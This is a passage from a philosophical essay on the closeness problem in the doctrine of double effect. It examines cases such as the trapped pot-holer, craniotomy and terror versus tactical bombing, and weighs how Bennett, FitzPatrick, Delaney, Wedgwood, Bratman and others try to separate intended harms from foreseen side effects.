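Suppose you are charged with murder and say that you intended to kill a mammal, not a human being. You can't deny that you intended a death, because a merely apparent death would not have satisfied the magnate. But you shot the zookeeper because he was the first mammal you saw, and you would have shot a zebra just as readily. You knew he was human, but that knowledge doesn't help explain why you shot him. Killing a human being wasn't your means of killing a mammal either, because there was only one killing.

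### Is description-relativity to blame?

In the zoo case, the trouble does come from description-relativity. The mammal's death *was* the zookeeper's death, but Pruss explains why we can't assume that someone who intends an event under one description also intends it under every other true description. Suppose that Marcus kills Cicero to help Tully, whose writing has to compete with Cicero's, not knowing that Cicero and Tully are the same man. His intention to kill Cicero explains the stabbing, but it would make no sense to say that he intended to kill Tully for Tully's benefit. Intentions have to depend on descriptions to explain what people do.

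In Johnston's case, though, the detonation and the deaths it causes are separate events, and the bombers know about all of them. The difficulty arises because people can intend a cause without intending every effect they know it will have, which would be true even if we only ever described each event in one way. Description-relativity therefore explains only part of the problem. It matters most when someone tries to solve the problem by arguing that the harm and the means are the same thing. McMahan says that even if making the civilians look dead and killing them are the same effect, the terror bomber may intend that effect under the first description and not under the second.

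Anscombe had done more than anyone to establish that actions are intentional under descriptions, and she was furious at how people exploited the idea. In *War and Murder* (1961), she blames a theory of mind she calls Cartesian, on which an intention is an inner act we can produce at will. If our intentions determine whether we act well or badly, and we can choose them, then we can make any action lawful by "directing" our intention suitably. She says this means making a little speech to yourself that starts "What I mean to be doing is...".

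Anscombe thought it nonsense to pretend that you don't intend the means you take to your end. One of her examples of this pretence is a seventeenth-century doctrine that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master so long as he does so only to keep his job. Another is a schoolmaster who puzzled a Catholic boy she knew by calling it an accident that anyone was in Hiroshima and Nagasaki when the bombs fell.

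Anscombe considered the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended effects from foreseen ones, essential to Christian ethics. If I go to prison rather than do something, for example, I don't intend to lose my job, though I know that I will. Like Aquinas, she held that a private person may kill in self-defence only as a side effect. She admitted that the distinction is a fine one in some cases of self-defence, and that it can sometimes be difficult to tell the means from something incidental to the means but inseparable from it in the circumstances. But she denied that the obliteration bombing of a city was a borderline case.

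This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have changed his intention by talking to himself, but the explorers' excuse doesn't rely on inner speech. It would be no better or worse if they had never thought of it. We know what they need from the blast because we know what they would do if the man survived or another exit opened.

Anscombe discussed the pot-holer in 1982, in *Action, Intention and "Double Effect"*, which Delaney reads as a cautious endorsement of closeness. In one variation, the trapped people can escape by moving a rock, but moving it will crush the pot-holer's head. They may want to say that they are only moving a rock out of the way. She compares this to saying that you are merely moving a knife through a region of space when somebody's neck is there. An action can be intentional under several descriptions, so choosing one doesn't rule out the others. The circumstances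 and the immediate facts about your chosen means determine which descriptions you have to accept. She thinks there is more room to deny that they intended to crush his head if the rock has to travel some way before it reaches him.

Anscombe is right that an action can be intentional under several descriptions, as the pumping was. But the pumper moves his arm *in order to* pump, and pumps *in order to* replenish the water supply. The trapped people don't move the rock in order to crush the man's head, or crush his head in order to move the rock. If asked why they are crushing his head, they can say that it isn't for anything and just comes with moving the rock. The indifferent pumper gave much the same answer about the poison, and Anscombe accepted it in *Intention*. To treat the two cases differently, she has to rely on how immediately the harm follows from the means, as well as on the question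 "Why?" Immediacy is a matter of degree, so this brings back Foot's question about where to draw the line.

### Several problems with one name

Philosophers who write about the closeness problem sometimes raise different objections. Foot asked for a criterion of closeness. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that the principle can't separate two operations that its defenders want to separate. McMahan worries that agents could narrow their intentions so far that the principle would condemn hardly anything. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, combines these points into one objection. As he presents it, intentions are so fine-grained that in almost any situation a person need not intend harm, so the principle needs a closeness criterion, which is extremely difficult to find. He thinks philosophers have exaggerated the problem.

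The philosopher Alison Hills, whose view Chyrowicz summarises, separates whether intended and foreseen effects differ from whether we can tell what a particular person intended. The principle would be false if the effects didn't differ, but if they do and we can't detect the difference, it might be true but of little practical use.

An answer to one of these complaints may not answer another. If we said that people intend every effect they are certain their acts will have, we would satisfy Foot's request for a clear line and condemn the explorers, but we would also condemn the tactical bomber.

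Pruss argues that a story like Foot's is not enough to refute the principle. The critic has to persuade us both that the act is wrong and that the agent did not intend the harm, but people who think the explorers did wrong also tend to think it is sophistry to say they didn't mean to kill the man. The critic therefore needs an independent reason to say that the death was unintended. The strict account provides one, and Pruss accepts that in the zoo case this is a serious problem for the traditional principle.

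Harrison Lee criticises theories on which nobody can intend certain ends without also intending some of their inevitable or probable consequences. According to the PhilPeople abstract of his 2021 article *Four Objections to a Broad Scope Theory of Intention*, he argues that some versions inspired by Aquinas collapse into the view that we intend everything we expect to result from our actions. He says this view is false, partly because it implies that we also intend all the good effects we expect. On that view, a tactical bomber who expects the ruined district to get better housing after the war would have to intend the housing. In his doctoral research, as summarised on Baylor University's page *J. Harrison Lee*, he argues that intentions are narrow and that rules against intending harm therefore fail to give the expected verdicts in standard cases.

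Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, surveys the formulations of the objection and argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how they differ. He suggests that the strongest version may be a dilemma built from two existing formulations, and argues that nobody has solved it. Defenders of the principle already face a dilemma in the cases of the explorers and the bombers. If they keep to the strict account, they must accept the explorers' excuse. If they count harms close to the means as intended, they need a rule that covers the man in the cave but not the civilians near the munitions factory, and they can't choose that rule according to which killings they want to forbid.

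## Can we define when a harm is too close to the means to count as a side effect?

A closeness criterion has to count the harm the explorers cause as too close to their means to be a side effect, but not the harm the tactical bomber causes. In Pruss's (2020) analogy, intentions are arrows and the target is the act that it is wrong to intend. A closeness criterion broadens the arrows so that they hit the target more easily, but it risks making them so broad that the tactical bomber's arrow hits it too.

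Bennett made the most thorough search for such a rule in *The Act Itself* (1995). By then he thought it crazy to say that the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill, and he wanted to know what rules that claim out. According to Chyrowicz, he tried four relations that might bind a harm to a means, rejected them all, and settled on a fifth without much enthusiasm. He assumed throughout that the agent knows how the means and the harm are connected.

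### Certainty and logical necessity

The simplest rule appeals to causal certainty:

*An agent who intends a means also intends every effect that the means makes inevitable.*

One proposed rule is that people intend any harm their means make inevitable. Under this rule, the explorers who blow up the pot-holer intend his death, and the doctor who crushes the child's skull intends the child's death. The bomber who needs people only to look dead also intends their deaths, because he has no other way to keep them looking dead for so long. But the rule implies that the tactical bomber intends the deaths that bombing the factory makes inevitable, and that the surgeon who removes a cancerous womb intends the death of the child inside it. Bennett rejected the rule because it groups together cases that defenders of the principle of double effect want to separate.

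The rule also gives the wrong result in ordinary cases. Chyrowicz cites an example from the philosopher Lawrence Masek, in which someone switches on a reading lamp and turns up the air conditioning so that the lamp doesn't warm the room. The rule implies that she intends the lamp's heat, even though she is trying to counteract it.

A stricter rule replaces inevitability with logic:

*An agent who intends a means also intends every effect that the means logically entails.*

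If a harm counts as intended only when the means logically entails it, the tactical bomber doesn't intend to kill the factory's neighbours, because its destruction doesn't entail their deaths. But on this test, the agents in the other cases don't intend the deaths they cause either. Bennett grants that a doctor who intends to crush a skull intends to change its shape. The child's death doesn't follow from the crushing with the same necessity, since God could restore the head afterwards. A miracle could also put the pot-holer back together or revive the bombed civilians. Conceptual necessity gives the same result, because the concept of a crushed skull doesn't include its owner's death.

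### One event or one act

Foot's reply to Hart suggested a different rule:

*If the means and the harm are the same event, an agent who intends one intends the other.*

The factory collapses in one place and the civilians die in another, so the tactical bomber's means and the harm are two events. But in the craniotomy case, we can also call the crushing of the skull and the child's death two events if the child dies a second later, or after a much shorter interval. By dividing time finely enough, we could even separate the terror bomber's blast from his victims' deaths. Bennett thought no defender of the principle would take such an excuse seriously. Chyrowicz notes that Nelkin and Rickless also discuss this difficulty in their 2015 survey of proposed solutions.

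Bennett also considered whether a killing is intended if it is the same act as something the agent does intentionally. On the Davidson-Anscombe thesis, the doctor's crushing the skull is his killing the child, because he doesn't have to do anything further to kill it. By this test, the doctor would intend the killing. But the tactical bomber would also intend to kill the civilians, because his bombing the factory is his killing them for the same reason. Act identity therefore gives the same verdicts as causal certainty.

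### What an ordinary person finds inconceivable

The rule that Bennett finally offered relies on imagination:

*An agent who intends a means also intends any effect that an ordinary person finds it inconceivable to separate from that means.*

In a passage that Delaney quotes, Bennett says we can easily imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the civilians, or a way of bringing a fetus to term outside the womb. But we have no idea what it would be like to destroy a baby's head and keep the baby, or to turn a heap of ashes back into a person. He calls this answer "rather loose" but suspects it is all there is to the distinction.

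The rule works for the explorers, the doctor and the tactical bomber. With the seeming deaths, the answer depends on whether we describe the bomber's means as blowing people to pieces or as making them seem dead. Nobody can imagine people surviving the first, but it is easy to imagine living people who seem dead, as McMahan's civilians do while they hide in their shelters.

| Rule | Pot-holer | Craniotomy | Seeming deaths | Tactical bomber |
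|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verdict that defenders want* | *Intended* | *Intended* | *Intended* | *Side effect* |
| Causal certainty | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Logical necessity | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| Same event | Depends on timing | Depends on timing | Depends on timing | Side effect |
| Same act | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
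| Inconceivable apart | Intended | Intended | Depends on description | Side effect |

Chyrowicz reports two objections to Bennett's rule, for which she cites Delaney, Di Nucci, and Nelkin and Rickless. First, if the enemy keeps weapons in the cellars of a building where civilians live, killing the residents seems very close to bombing the building, but we can imagine that they survive. Second, people differ in what they can imagine, so an effect may be inconceivable to one ordinary person and intelligible to another. Delaney adds that he has no idea what the rule implies about killing one of two conjoined twins who share vital organs.

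What people can imagine also changes with technology. A surgeon in 1850 had probably never thought of an artificial womb. By Bennett's rule, he might have intended the child's death when he removed a cancerous womb. By the same rule, a surgeon who performs the operation today does not intend the death, though both surgeons have the same plan.

Bennett gave the distinction little moral weight. He allowed the tactical bomber a small moral advantage over the terror bomber only when the civilian deaths are likely but not certain, because the tactical bomber can then try to miss the civilians.

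### Causing a death and constituting it

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, argues that Bennett overlooked a better candidate. He first answers Bennett's terror bomber as Delaney does, but recognizes that the bomber can still claim that his means is only to hit people hard enough to leave them looking dead.

To block this claim, FitzPatrick distinguishes causing a harm from constituting it. When a runaway trolley turns onto a side track and kills a man there, its turning *causes* his death, which happens later and somewhere else. In the cave, the detonation causes the pot-holer's body to fly apart, and it also causes his death. But the flying apart doesn't go on to cause the death as a further result. In the circumstances, it is what his death consists in. FitzPatrick calls this relation *constitution*, and with the qualifications he adds,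 his rule is:

*If an agent intends one state of affairs, and knows that it would constitute another by nature and not by convention, she intends the other too.*

Here, a state of affairs is something that can be the case, such as the child's having a crushed skull. FitzPatrick says that the crushing constitutes the child's serious injury or death, so the doctor intends that harm. The same goes for the pot-holer's death, and for the deaths of people who look dead after an ordinary lethal bomb hits them. The destruction of the factory causes the deaths nearby but does not constitute them, so the tactical bomber's victims die as a side effect. Defenders of the principle want these verdicts in all four cases.

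The account also avoids the objections that defeated Bennett's candidates. The trolley driver may be certain that the man will die, but that is irrelevant if turning the trolley only causes his death. A crushed skull can constitute a fatal injury in the actual circumstances even if it was logically possible for a miracle to save the child. FitzPatrick accepts that the driver's turning the trolley *is* her killing the man, but constitution relates states of affairs, and the trolley's being on the side track does not constitute the man's death.

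He also rejects Hart's suggestion, which Quinn criticised, that a harm is too close when acts of that kind invariably lead to harms of that kind. Only the relation in the particular case counts, so we don't need to know how often people survive explosions.

The account even covers deaths that contribute nothing to the agent's plan. FitzPatrick describes a bomber who plans to destroy an evacuated city so that a government watching from afar will believe its people are dead. At the last minute he learns that they have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. FitzPatrick thinks the destruction of an inhabited city is too close to the deaths of its inhabitants for those deaths to count as a side effect. The rule also seems to handle Pruss's zoo case, because you knew that the mammal you shot was a human being.

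### Where constitution runs into trouble

Suppose a woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him long enough to escape. She knows that nobody will be able to stop the bleeding, and he dies the next day. In FitzPatrick's view, the wounding and the death are plainly distinct events, so the cut leads to the death but doesn't constitute it. He concludes that she can intend the wound without intending the death. He says the same about Bennett's example of a politician who weakens a union to prevent a strike at Christmas and foresees that the union will eventually fall apart.

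Many deaths are slower than the pot-holer's and faster than this attacker's, so the account has a grey area. FitzPatrick accepts this because he thinks an account is useful if it settles the clear cases and explains why the others are unclear. We can still distinguish day from night even though dusk falls between them.

The clear cases cause more difficulty than the grey area. In McMahan's example, the woman with the flame-thrower kills her attacker in the process of stopping him. On FitzPatrick's rule, she seems to intend the death, whereas the woman with the knife does not. Both women want only to stop an attack and know that the attacker will die. If an intended death is harder to justify, the woman with the flame-thrower needs a stronger justification simply because her weapon kills faster.

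In the hysterectomy case, the child may die almost as soon as the surgeon removes the womb. FitzPatrick says that the removal and the death are still distinct events because they happen to different objects, the womb and the child. He compares the surgeon to someone who needs a plank and pulls it out from under a person standing on it. The person falls at once, but removing the plank doesn't constitute the injury. Chyrowicz objects that although a hysterectomy as such doesn't include a child's death, it comes to include one when the woman is pregnant and the child is too young to live outside her body.

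FitzPatrick can answer that the operation takes the child from the only place where it can live, and the child dies as a result. But a physiologist could describe the craniotomy in much the same way. Crushing the skull destroys the brain, the child's heart and breathing stop, and the child dies as a result. This may be why FitzPatrick usually writes that the crushing constitutes the child's being "seriously injured or killed". The crushing more plausibly constitutes the injury than the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution has emerged for the similar contrast between an abortion and a hysterectomy.

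FitzPatrick extends his account to area bombing, in which a pilot destroys a whole area, including the civilians in it, to kill one militant hiding there. FitzPatrick says that destroying the area constitutes destroying its occupants, much as erasing a computer file constitutes erasing the text in it. So the pilot intends the civilian deaths, even though he would have done the same if no civilians had been there. FitzPatrick still thinks terror bombing is usually worse, because the terror bomber seeks out the deaths, while the area bomber acts in spite of them.

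That concession weakens the appeal of the principle of double effect, which people found attractive because it seemed to capture the difference between seeking deaths out and acting in spite of them. On FitzPatrick's account, both of these pilots intend to kill civilians, so we need another distinction to explain why one of them does something worse. The tactical bomber's position also becomes less secure, because if his bombs will flatten both the factory and the street beside it, someone has to decide whether he is bombing a factory or an area. FitzPatrick leaves open what to say about civilians whom the enemy uses as human shields inside a military bunker.

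FitzPatrick excludes conventional relations because of a grading example. Under a university's rules, a student who gets an F is ineligible for financial aid, so getting the F constitutes losing his eligibility. His teacher knows the rule and thinks it unfair, but gives him the F he deserves. It seems wrong to say that she intends him to lose his aid. FitzPatrick considers accepting that she does, but prefers to make an exception. Other people made the rule and enforce it, so she can say that the loss of aid is their doing.

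This is a sensible claim about who is *responsible* for the loss, but it is less clear why it should affect what the teacher *intends*, since her plan would be the same if the connection between the grade and the aid were a law of nature. Natural examples are also a problem for FitzPatrick's rule. Suppose a tired man takes the last free seat on a bus, knowing that the woman behind him will have to stand. In the circumstances, his occupying the seat constitutes there being no seat left for her, rather than causing a shortage later. The rule therefore implies that he intends there to be no seat for her, although he only wanted to sit down.

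FitzPatrick supports his rule with an analogy to shooting. He says you can't aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target that the spot helps to make up. But an archer who aims at a spot on a canvas also aims at the canvas in this physical sense, even if he mistakes it for a bare wall. Intention depends on how the agent thinks of what he is doing, so FitzPatrick has to add that the agent knows about the constitution. The man on the bus knows about it and still doesn't seem to intend that the woman stand.

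Delaney complains more broadly that talk of constitution is mere stipulation. Metaphysicians notoriously struggle to say when one state of affairs constitutes another, and he thinks the word only gives a fashionable name to our rough sense that two things are close. FitzPatrick agrees that he can't provide necessary and sufficient conditions, and doubts that anyone could without false precision. Delaney's complaint is too strong, because we can check whether two events differ in time or happen to different objects without consulting our moral views. The more serious problem is that people can know that what they intend constitutes a harm and still seem not to be aiming at the harm.

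### Intentions that an agent cannot hold apart

Delaney looks for the connection in the agent's intentions instead. He grants that blowing a man to bits and killing him can be separated conceptually, logically and metaphysically. But he argues that the ordinary concept of intention doesn't always let us divide what someone does into an intended part and a foreseen part. He calls this idea intention consolidation and develops it in two ways.

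On one version, the explorers have a single complex intention, *to blow the man to bits and kill him*, which includes the killing. On the other, they have two intentions, to blow him to bits and to kill him, and no rational person who knows the facts could have the first without the second. The explorers then adopt the man's death as an unwelcome end in itself. On both versions they intend his death. The bombers in Johnston's case, who detonate nuclear weapons over civilians to produce a picture on a screen, likewise intend the civilians' deaths.

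Delaney admits that neither version fits well with how we normally think. We expect a means to be useful, and the man's death is useless to the explorers. We also expect people to want their ends for their own sake, and the explorers don't want him dead at all. Delaney prefers the version with two intentions because he can't make much sense of a wholly useless means, whereas people often say they intend to do something they don't want to do.

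They do say this, but usually about a means. A patient may intend to go to the dentist without wanting to, but he goes because he wants healthy teeth. Delaney needs the explorers to have an end that they don't want for itself and that brings them nothing else they want, which is much stranger.

Delaney limits how far intentions consolidate. A runner who enters the Boston Marathon in new shoes knows he will wear them down, and does so reluctantly, but Delaney thinks he doesn't intend to. Intentions consolidate only when their objects have "felt closeness", Delaney's phrase for the idea in Foot's article. He concedes that felt closeness is vague and that he can't analyse it further. His account is slightly circular, since intentions consolidate when effects are too close, but he thinks the circularity is harmless. He endorses closeness only with reservations, mainly because nobody has found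 a precise standard for it.

Chyrowicz, citing Nelkin and Rickless, objects that felt closeness is just as imprecise as the inconceivability test that Delaney criticises. This objection seems right, and relying on felt closeness may also violate Delaney's own requirement that we not settle what people intend by first deciding what they may do. Someone may feel that the explosion in the cave and the death belong together because the explosion appals them, and Delaney offers no way to tell that feeling apart from a moral verdict.

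### Targets

Delaney can explain why the harm feels close in some cases. Suppose the weapons lie under a school, so the pilot has to bomb the school to destroy them. Suppose also that he aims at the civilians themselves, because his guidance system uses their movements to locate the weapons. Delaney thinks this raid is no better than terror bombing. The civilians are no more likely to die than in the standard tactical raid, but they have become targets, and he suggests that this can be enough to make their deaths intended.

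Dolphins swim above tuna, where fishermen can see them, so tuna fishermen cast their nets over the dolphins to catch the tuna below, and often kill the dolphins. They would much rather not, but Delaney thinks we can reasonably say that they intend to catch and kill dolphins. In another of his examples, an FBI agent has only a gun and a few moments to stop a terrorist cell. A hostage wearing a belt of explosives is standing beneath the main support of the terrorists' building. The agent shoots at the belt, and the explosion kills the hostage and brings the building down. Delaney holds that the agent intends to kill the hostage.

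Targeting comes in degrees. A tactical bomber may check for civilian deaths only to make an accurate report. But Delaney thinks the raid may become objectionable if the bomber checks in order to decide whether to bomb again, because he is then using the deaths to guide his bombing.

That pilot does use the deaths, as evidence, but most of Delaney's examples of targeting are different. The fishermen benefit from where the dolphins swim, and the pilot above the school benefits from how the civilians move, but neither benefits from the deaths. These examples show that people can exploit their victims, which may well be wrong, but they don't show that people who do so intend the harm. Delaney acknowledges that reasonable people can describe the fishermen as intending only to cast their nets over the dolphins, and that such descriptions led Quinn to stop requiring that the harm be intended. Delaney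 also doesn't claim that targeting explains every case of closeness.

### Intending something that is bad news

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed a solution in 2011 that enlarges the target instead of broadening the arrow. He holds that we normally have a stronger reason against an act if a bad state of affairs is one of its intended effects than if it is an unintended one. As Chyrowicz explains his view, what counts as bad doesn't have to be the death itself. A state of affairs is bad if it meets two conditions:

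1. A person of good character, who knows what such things generally lead to when other things are equal, would regard it as bad news.
2. In the case at hand, things do turn out badly in roughly the way she would expect.

Wedgwood applies this to two trolley cases. In one, somebody pushes a man with a large backpack off a bridge so that he stops a trolley that would otherwise hit five people. Any decent person would think it bad news that a trolley had hit a man, even before hearing whether he had survived. In the other case, somebody diverts the trolley onto a side track where one man is sitting. The news that a trolley has changed tracks isn't bad in itself. So the person who pushes the man intends something bad, and the person who diverts the trolley doesn't.

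On this view it doesn't matter whether the explorers intend the pot-holer's death, because they intend to tear his body apart, and that is bad enough. The same reasoning applies to the craniotomy and the seeming deaths. It apparently also applies to Johnston's case, because a nuclear explosion over a town is terrible news even before we know how many people died. Wedgwood can reach these verdicts without stretching the concept of intention.

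Nelkin and Rickless, and Di Nucci, object that a good person's reaction to the news depends on how much it includes. She will be dismayed if we tell her that a trolley has turned onto a side track where a workman is stuck, that a surgeon has removed a pregnant woman's womb, or that a pilot has bombed a factory with people living next to it.

Wedgwood could reply that only the agent's own description of what he intends should count, but this would not answer the objection. The tactical bomber plans to destroy a factory, and the civilians next to it are not part of his plan. If he may leave them out of his description, the explorers can ask to leave the man out of theirs. They only need the dynamite to break up whatever is blocking the exit, and a person who heard only that the exit was clear would be delighted. To deny them that description, Wedgwood needs a rule for choosing how to describe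 the means.

### Can the principle manage without a criterion?

The philosopher T. A. Cavanaugh avoids calling the craniotomy a killing. According to Chyrowicz, he argues that the doctor intends to crush the child's head and so to do grave bodily harm to an innocent person, and that this is enough to make the operation impermissible. Nelkin and Rickless object that he never explains why the doctor can't intend to crush the head without intending to kill.

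In *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017), Stuchlik replied to Nelkin and Rickless and, according to Chyrowicz, sided with Cavanaugh. In 2021 he went further and argued that the principle of double effect needs no closeness criterion. He defends this view alongside an account of intentional action like Anscombe's, which many philosophers think makes the closeness problem especially acute.

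On Cavanaugh's view, an intention to do grave harm is enough, so he doesn't have to explain why the doctor must intend to kill. This is an advantage over FitzPatrick's account, since nobody has to measure the interval between the injury and the death. By the same reasoning, the explorers intend a terrible injury to the pot-holer, whether or not they intend his death.

The reply is still open to Hart's original move. The doctor can say that he needs only a narrower head and that the injury, like the death, is a side effect. Delaney has accused Cavanaugh of in effect repeating Hart's position. Cavanaugh's supporters could answer that narrowing a living child's head in this way simply *is* injuring the child. That is much easier to believe than the corresponding claim about death, but it still relies on a closeness criterion, even though the injury is closer to the narrowing than the death is.

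This approach is harder to apply to Johnston's bombers. The doctor and the explorers both plan to do something drastic to another person's body, but the bombers need only an explosion on a screen, and their plan doesn't require anything to happen to anybody. To show that they intend harm, we need a rule that connects the explosion to the people underneath it.

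## Does a careful account of plans show that the harm is intended after all?

To apply a closeness criterion, we start from a harm the agent expects and measure how closely it is connected to her means. We could start from her plan instead. If the terror bomber plans around the civilians' deaths and the tactical bomber doesn't, we can tell them apart without measuring closeness.

### What an intention does in a plan

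Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A woman who intends to visit her sister on Friday has settled that much and left the details for later. Her intention then plays three roles:

1. It sets her a problem about means, since she has to work out how to get there.
2. It rules out conflicting options, such as a Friday appointment in another town.
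3. It guides her efforts, so if the train doesn't run she looks for a bus.

She may also expect to come home tired. But she doesn't look for ways to tire herself out, and she won't refuse a seat on the train just to make sure she ends up tired.

In Bratman's version of the two bombers, one attacks a school to terrorise the population and the other attacks a munitions plant next to a school. Both know that the children will die. Di Nucci's *Embryo loss and double effect* quotes Bratman applying the three roles to the terror bomber. The bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs to use. If he is also thinking of moving some troops, and learns that this would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children, his plan to kill them stands in the way of the troop movement. If he hears in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he tries to follow them there.

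The tactical bomber does not consider how to kill the children, since he chooses his time and bombs to suit the plant. He has no reason to reject a troop movement that would empty the school, and a decent pilot would see the evacuation as a reason to favour it. If the children have moved, he still flies to the plant. An investigator with the squadron's orders and radio traffic could often detect these differences between the two raids without first deciding which was wrong.

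Bratman grants that the tactical bomber kills the children *intentionally* but denies that the bomber intends to kill them. Anscombe would not even have said that the indifferent pumper poisons the household intentionally. The principle of double effect can survive this disagreement because it depends on what people intend rather than on what they do intentionally. Bratman also leaves the moral question open. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he says his main interest is the commonsense psychology behind the principle, and that we can accept the psychology without giving it so much moral weight.

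In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci asks where the difference between the pilots' intentions comes from. Suppose both want to weaken the enemy, believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each do this, and know that they can't do one without the other. Since their goal and beliefs are the same, it looks as if one pilot simply picks the children and the other the plant.

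People with the same beliefs can act for different reasons. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, describe company directors who must close their production line for a month to retool. Closing in January would stop the workers from forming a union and also bring a small short-term gain. Suppose the directors choose January solely to stop the union. They expect and welcome the gain but don't intend it, and they would see no reason to reconsider if it disappeared. Likewise, the tactical bomber may know that the children's deaths would weaken the enemy, yet not be bombing for that reason.

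This doesn't make the tactical bomber a better man than the terror bomber. Bratman accepts that the two may differ only in the options they have, and that the tactical bomber might have bombed the school if that had been the only raid available. The three roles show what he intends on this raid, which may be quite different from what he would be willing to do on another.

### The same test for seeming deaths

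Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, uses Bratman's conception of intention to defend the doctrine. She thinks the difficulty of separating intended from foreseen effects did not require philosophers to reject the doctrine or recast it in entirely different terms. On her account, you intend as a means whatever you decide to bring about in order to achieve your end.

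Bennett's bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead until the war is over, is a harder case. At first he behaves exactly like the ordinary terror bomber. He picks a time when the civilians are at home, rejects any troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and follows them if they move. This behavior could be taken as evidence that he intends their deaths too.

But an evacuation prevents both the civilians' deaths and the appearance of their deaths, so we need another case to tell which of the two the bomber is pursuing. Suppose he learns that doctors in a hidden hospital can revive many of the victims and will keep them there until the surrender, while everyone outside believes they are dead. He doesn't need to work out how to stop the doctors. He has no reason to reject a plan that would send them more supplies, so long as nobody finds out. If he hears in flight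 that the hospital has opened, he still drops his bombs. By all three of Bratman's roles, he intends the seeming deaths and not the real ones, whereas defenders of the principle want the real deaths to count as intended.

On Bratman's account, an intention to make people look dead is only part of a plan, and the bomber has to complete it. He does so by deciding to drop high explosives on them. He therefore intends to blow people up, which Bennett's description leaves out and which sounds much worse than making their bodies "inoperative". Whether he also intends to kill them depends on whether Delaney is right that killing them is how he makes them look dead. By Hills's definition, he does if he decides to kill them *in order to* produce that appearance. If he decides only to hit them with a blast that he knows will have both effects, the definition alone doesn't settle whether he intends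 to kill them.

Di Nucci found another case with this structure in stem cell research. To obtain the cells, a researcher removes the outer layer of an embryo about five days old, which ends its development. Some critics say she intends the embryo's loss, whereas a couple trying to conceive only foresee that some embryos will die. But the researcher doesn't need to work out how to kill embryos, and wouldn't go on to kill one that somehow survived. By Bratman's test, she doesn't intend the loss any more than the couple do.

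A critic might reply that this reasoning would also excuse a surgeon who removes a healthy man's vital organs to save several other patients. Di Nucci accepts the comparison. The surgeon needs to deliberate only about how to remove the organs, and if the man miraculously lived without them, she wouldn't then kill him. Di Nucci counts this against the principle of double effect. Its defenders could instead say that Bratman's roles are only part of what intention involves, but they would then have to explain the rest.

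The legal philosopher Antony Duff's shorter test, known as the test of failure, is whether the agent would have failed if the harm had not occurred. The terror bomber's attack has failed if his victims walk out of the rubble unhurt, but the tactical bomber's attack can still be a complete success if the factory's neighbours do.

This test is a good way to express the difference between the two bombers, but it can't replace an account of what a plan includes. In Kamm's example of the townspeople who are too busy grieving to rebuild a bombed facility, the raid would fail without the deaths, but she thinks the planners need not intend them. We could say that the townspeople's survival would only *lead to* failure and wouldn't itself *be* a failure. But the terror bomber also cares about the deaths only because of what they lead to. We can say that his victims' survival is itself a failure only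 if we already know that killing them was part of his plan.

In the cases that raise the closeness problem, the test of failure supports the excuse, because the explorers and Bennett's bomber don't need anyone's death to succeed.

### Intending to blow people up

Humanitarian law distinguishes attacks on civilians from attacks on military targets that also kill civilians. One defence of this distinction takes up the idea that Bennett's bomber intends to blow people up, and it proceeds in three steps:

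1. People often intend a causal process with particular ingredients, as well as the result they want from it.
2. If an agent foresees a by-product as the direct result of a process she intends, it is morally equivalent to something she specifically intends. From her perspective, producing it is part of what makes the process what it is.
3. Bennett's bomber intends a process of blowing up civilians and foresees their deaths as its direct result. The tactical bomber intends a process of blowing up a factory, and people die because the process happens in a place where there are civilians.

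This defence leaves the strict account of intention in place. Bennett's bomber may be right that he doesn't intend the deaths, but they count morally as if he did. The same reasoning covers the explorers, who intend to blast a man's body apart, and the doctor, who intends to crush a child's skull. It doesn't require the deaths to be useful to any of these agents.

It doesn't obviously cover Johnston's bombers, who detonate nuclear weapons over towns so that an enemy will see the explosions on a screen. Civilians are no more an ingredient of that process than they are of blowing up a factory.

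The defence may also rule out an act that supporters of the principle want to allow. A doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal dose of morphine to relieve his pain intends a process in which the drug acts on his nervous system, and his death seems to result directly from it. She could answer that the drug relieves pain in one way and stops breathing in another, so there are two processes and she intends only one. But Bennett's bomber could say that the blast makes people lie still in one way and kills them in another. To accept her answer and reject his, we need a way to decide where one process ends and the next begins, and that is hardly easier than deciding when two effects are too close.

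### Means that leave something open

Pruss's zoo case makes the principle look too permissive for a different reason. If you shoot the zookeeper because he is the first mammal you see, you intend a death, but you can say that you don't intend to kill a human being.

One answer distinguishes closed-ended from open-ended means. A means is closed-ended if the plan specifies what the agent is to act on, and open-ended if she must fill in something later. "Kill that zebra" is closed-ended, whereas "kill the first mammal you see" is open-ended because you can't carry it out until you have found a mammal. If the first mammal you see is the zookeeper and you decide to go ahead, you intend to kill *him*. You steady the gun, keep him in your sights and follow him if he walks away, as we would expect from Bratman's third role.

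This makes your defence much less convincing. When you adopted the plan, you could truthfully say that you didn't intend to kill any particular person, but you can't say so when you pull the trigger. You could still insist that you intended his death only under the description "the death of this mammal". The reply is that a rule against intentionally killing innocent people protects them whether or not their killer cares that they are people. Likewise, an Oedipus who recognises his father and strikes him for blocking the road intends to strike that man.

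If this is right, the principle need not permit the shooting. But it doesn't help with the explorers or Bennett's bomber. They know whose bodies they are going to blow up, and deny only that they intend those people to die.

### Accepting the surgeon's excuse

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle instead keep a narrow account of intention and accept that a surgeon can perform a craniotomy without intending to kill the child. On their view, to choose is to adopt a *proposal*, a term they borrow from deliberative assemblies. A proposal includes a purpose and the means of achieving it. The agent intends both, and anything else she brings about is a side effect, even if it is certain to happen and closely accompanies her means.

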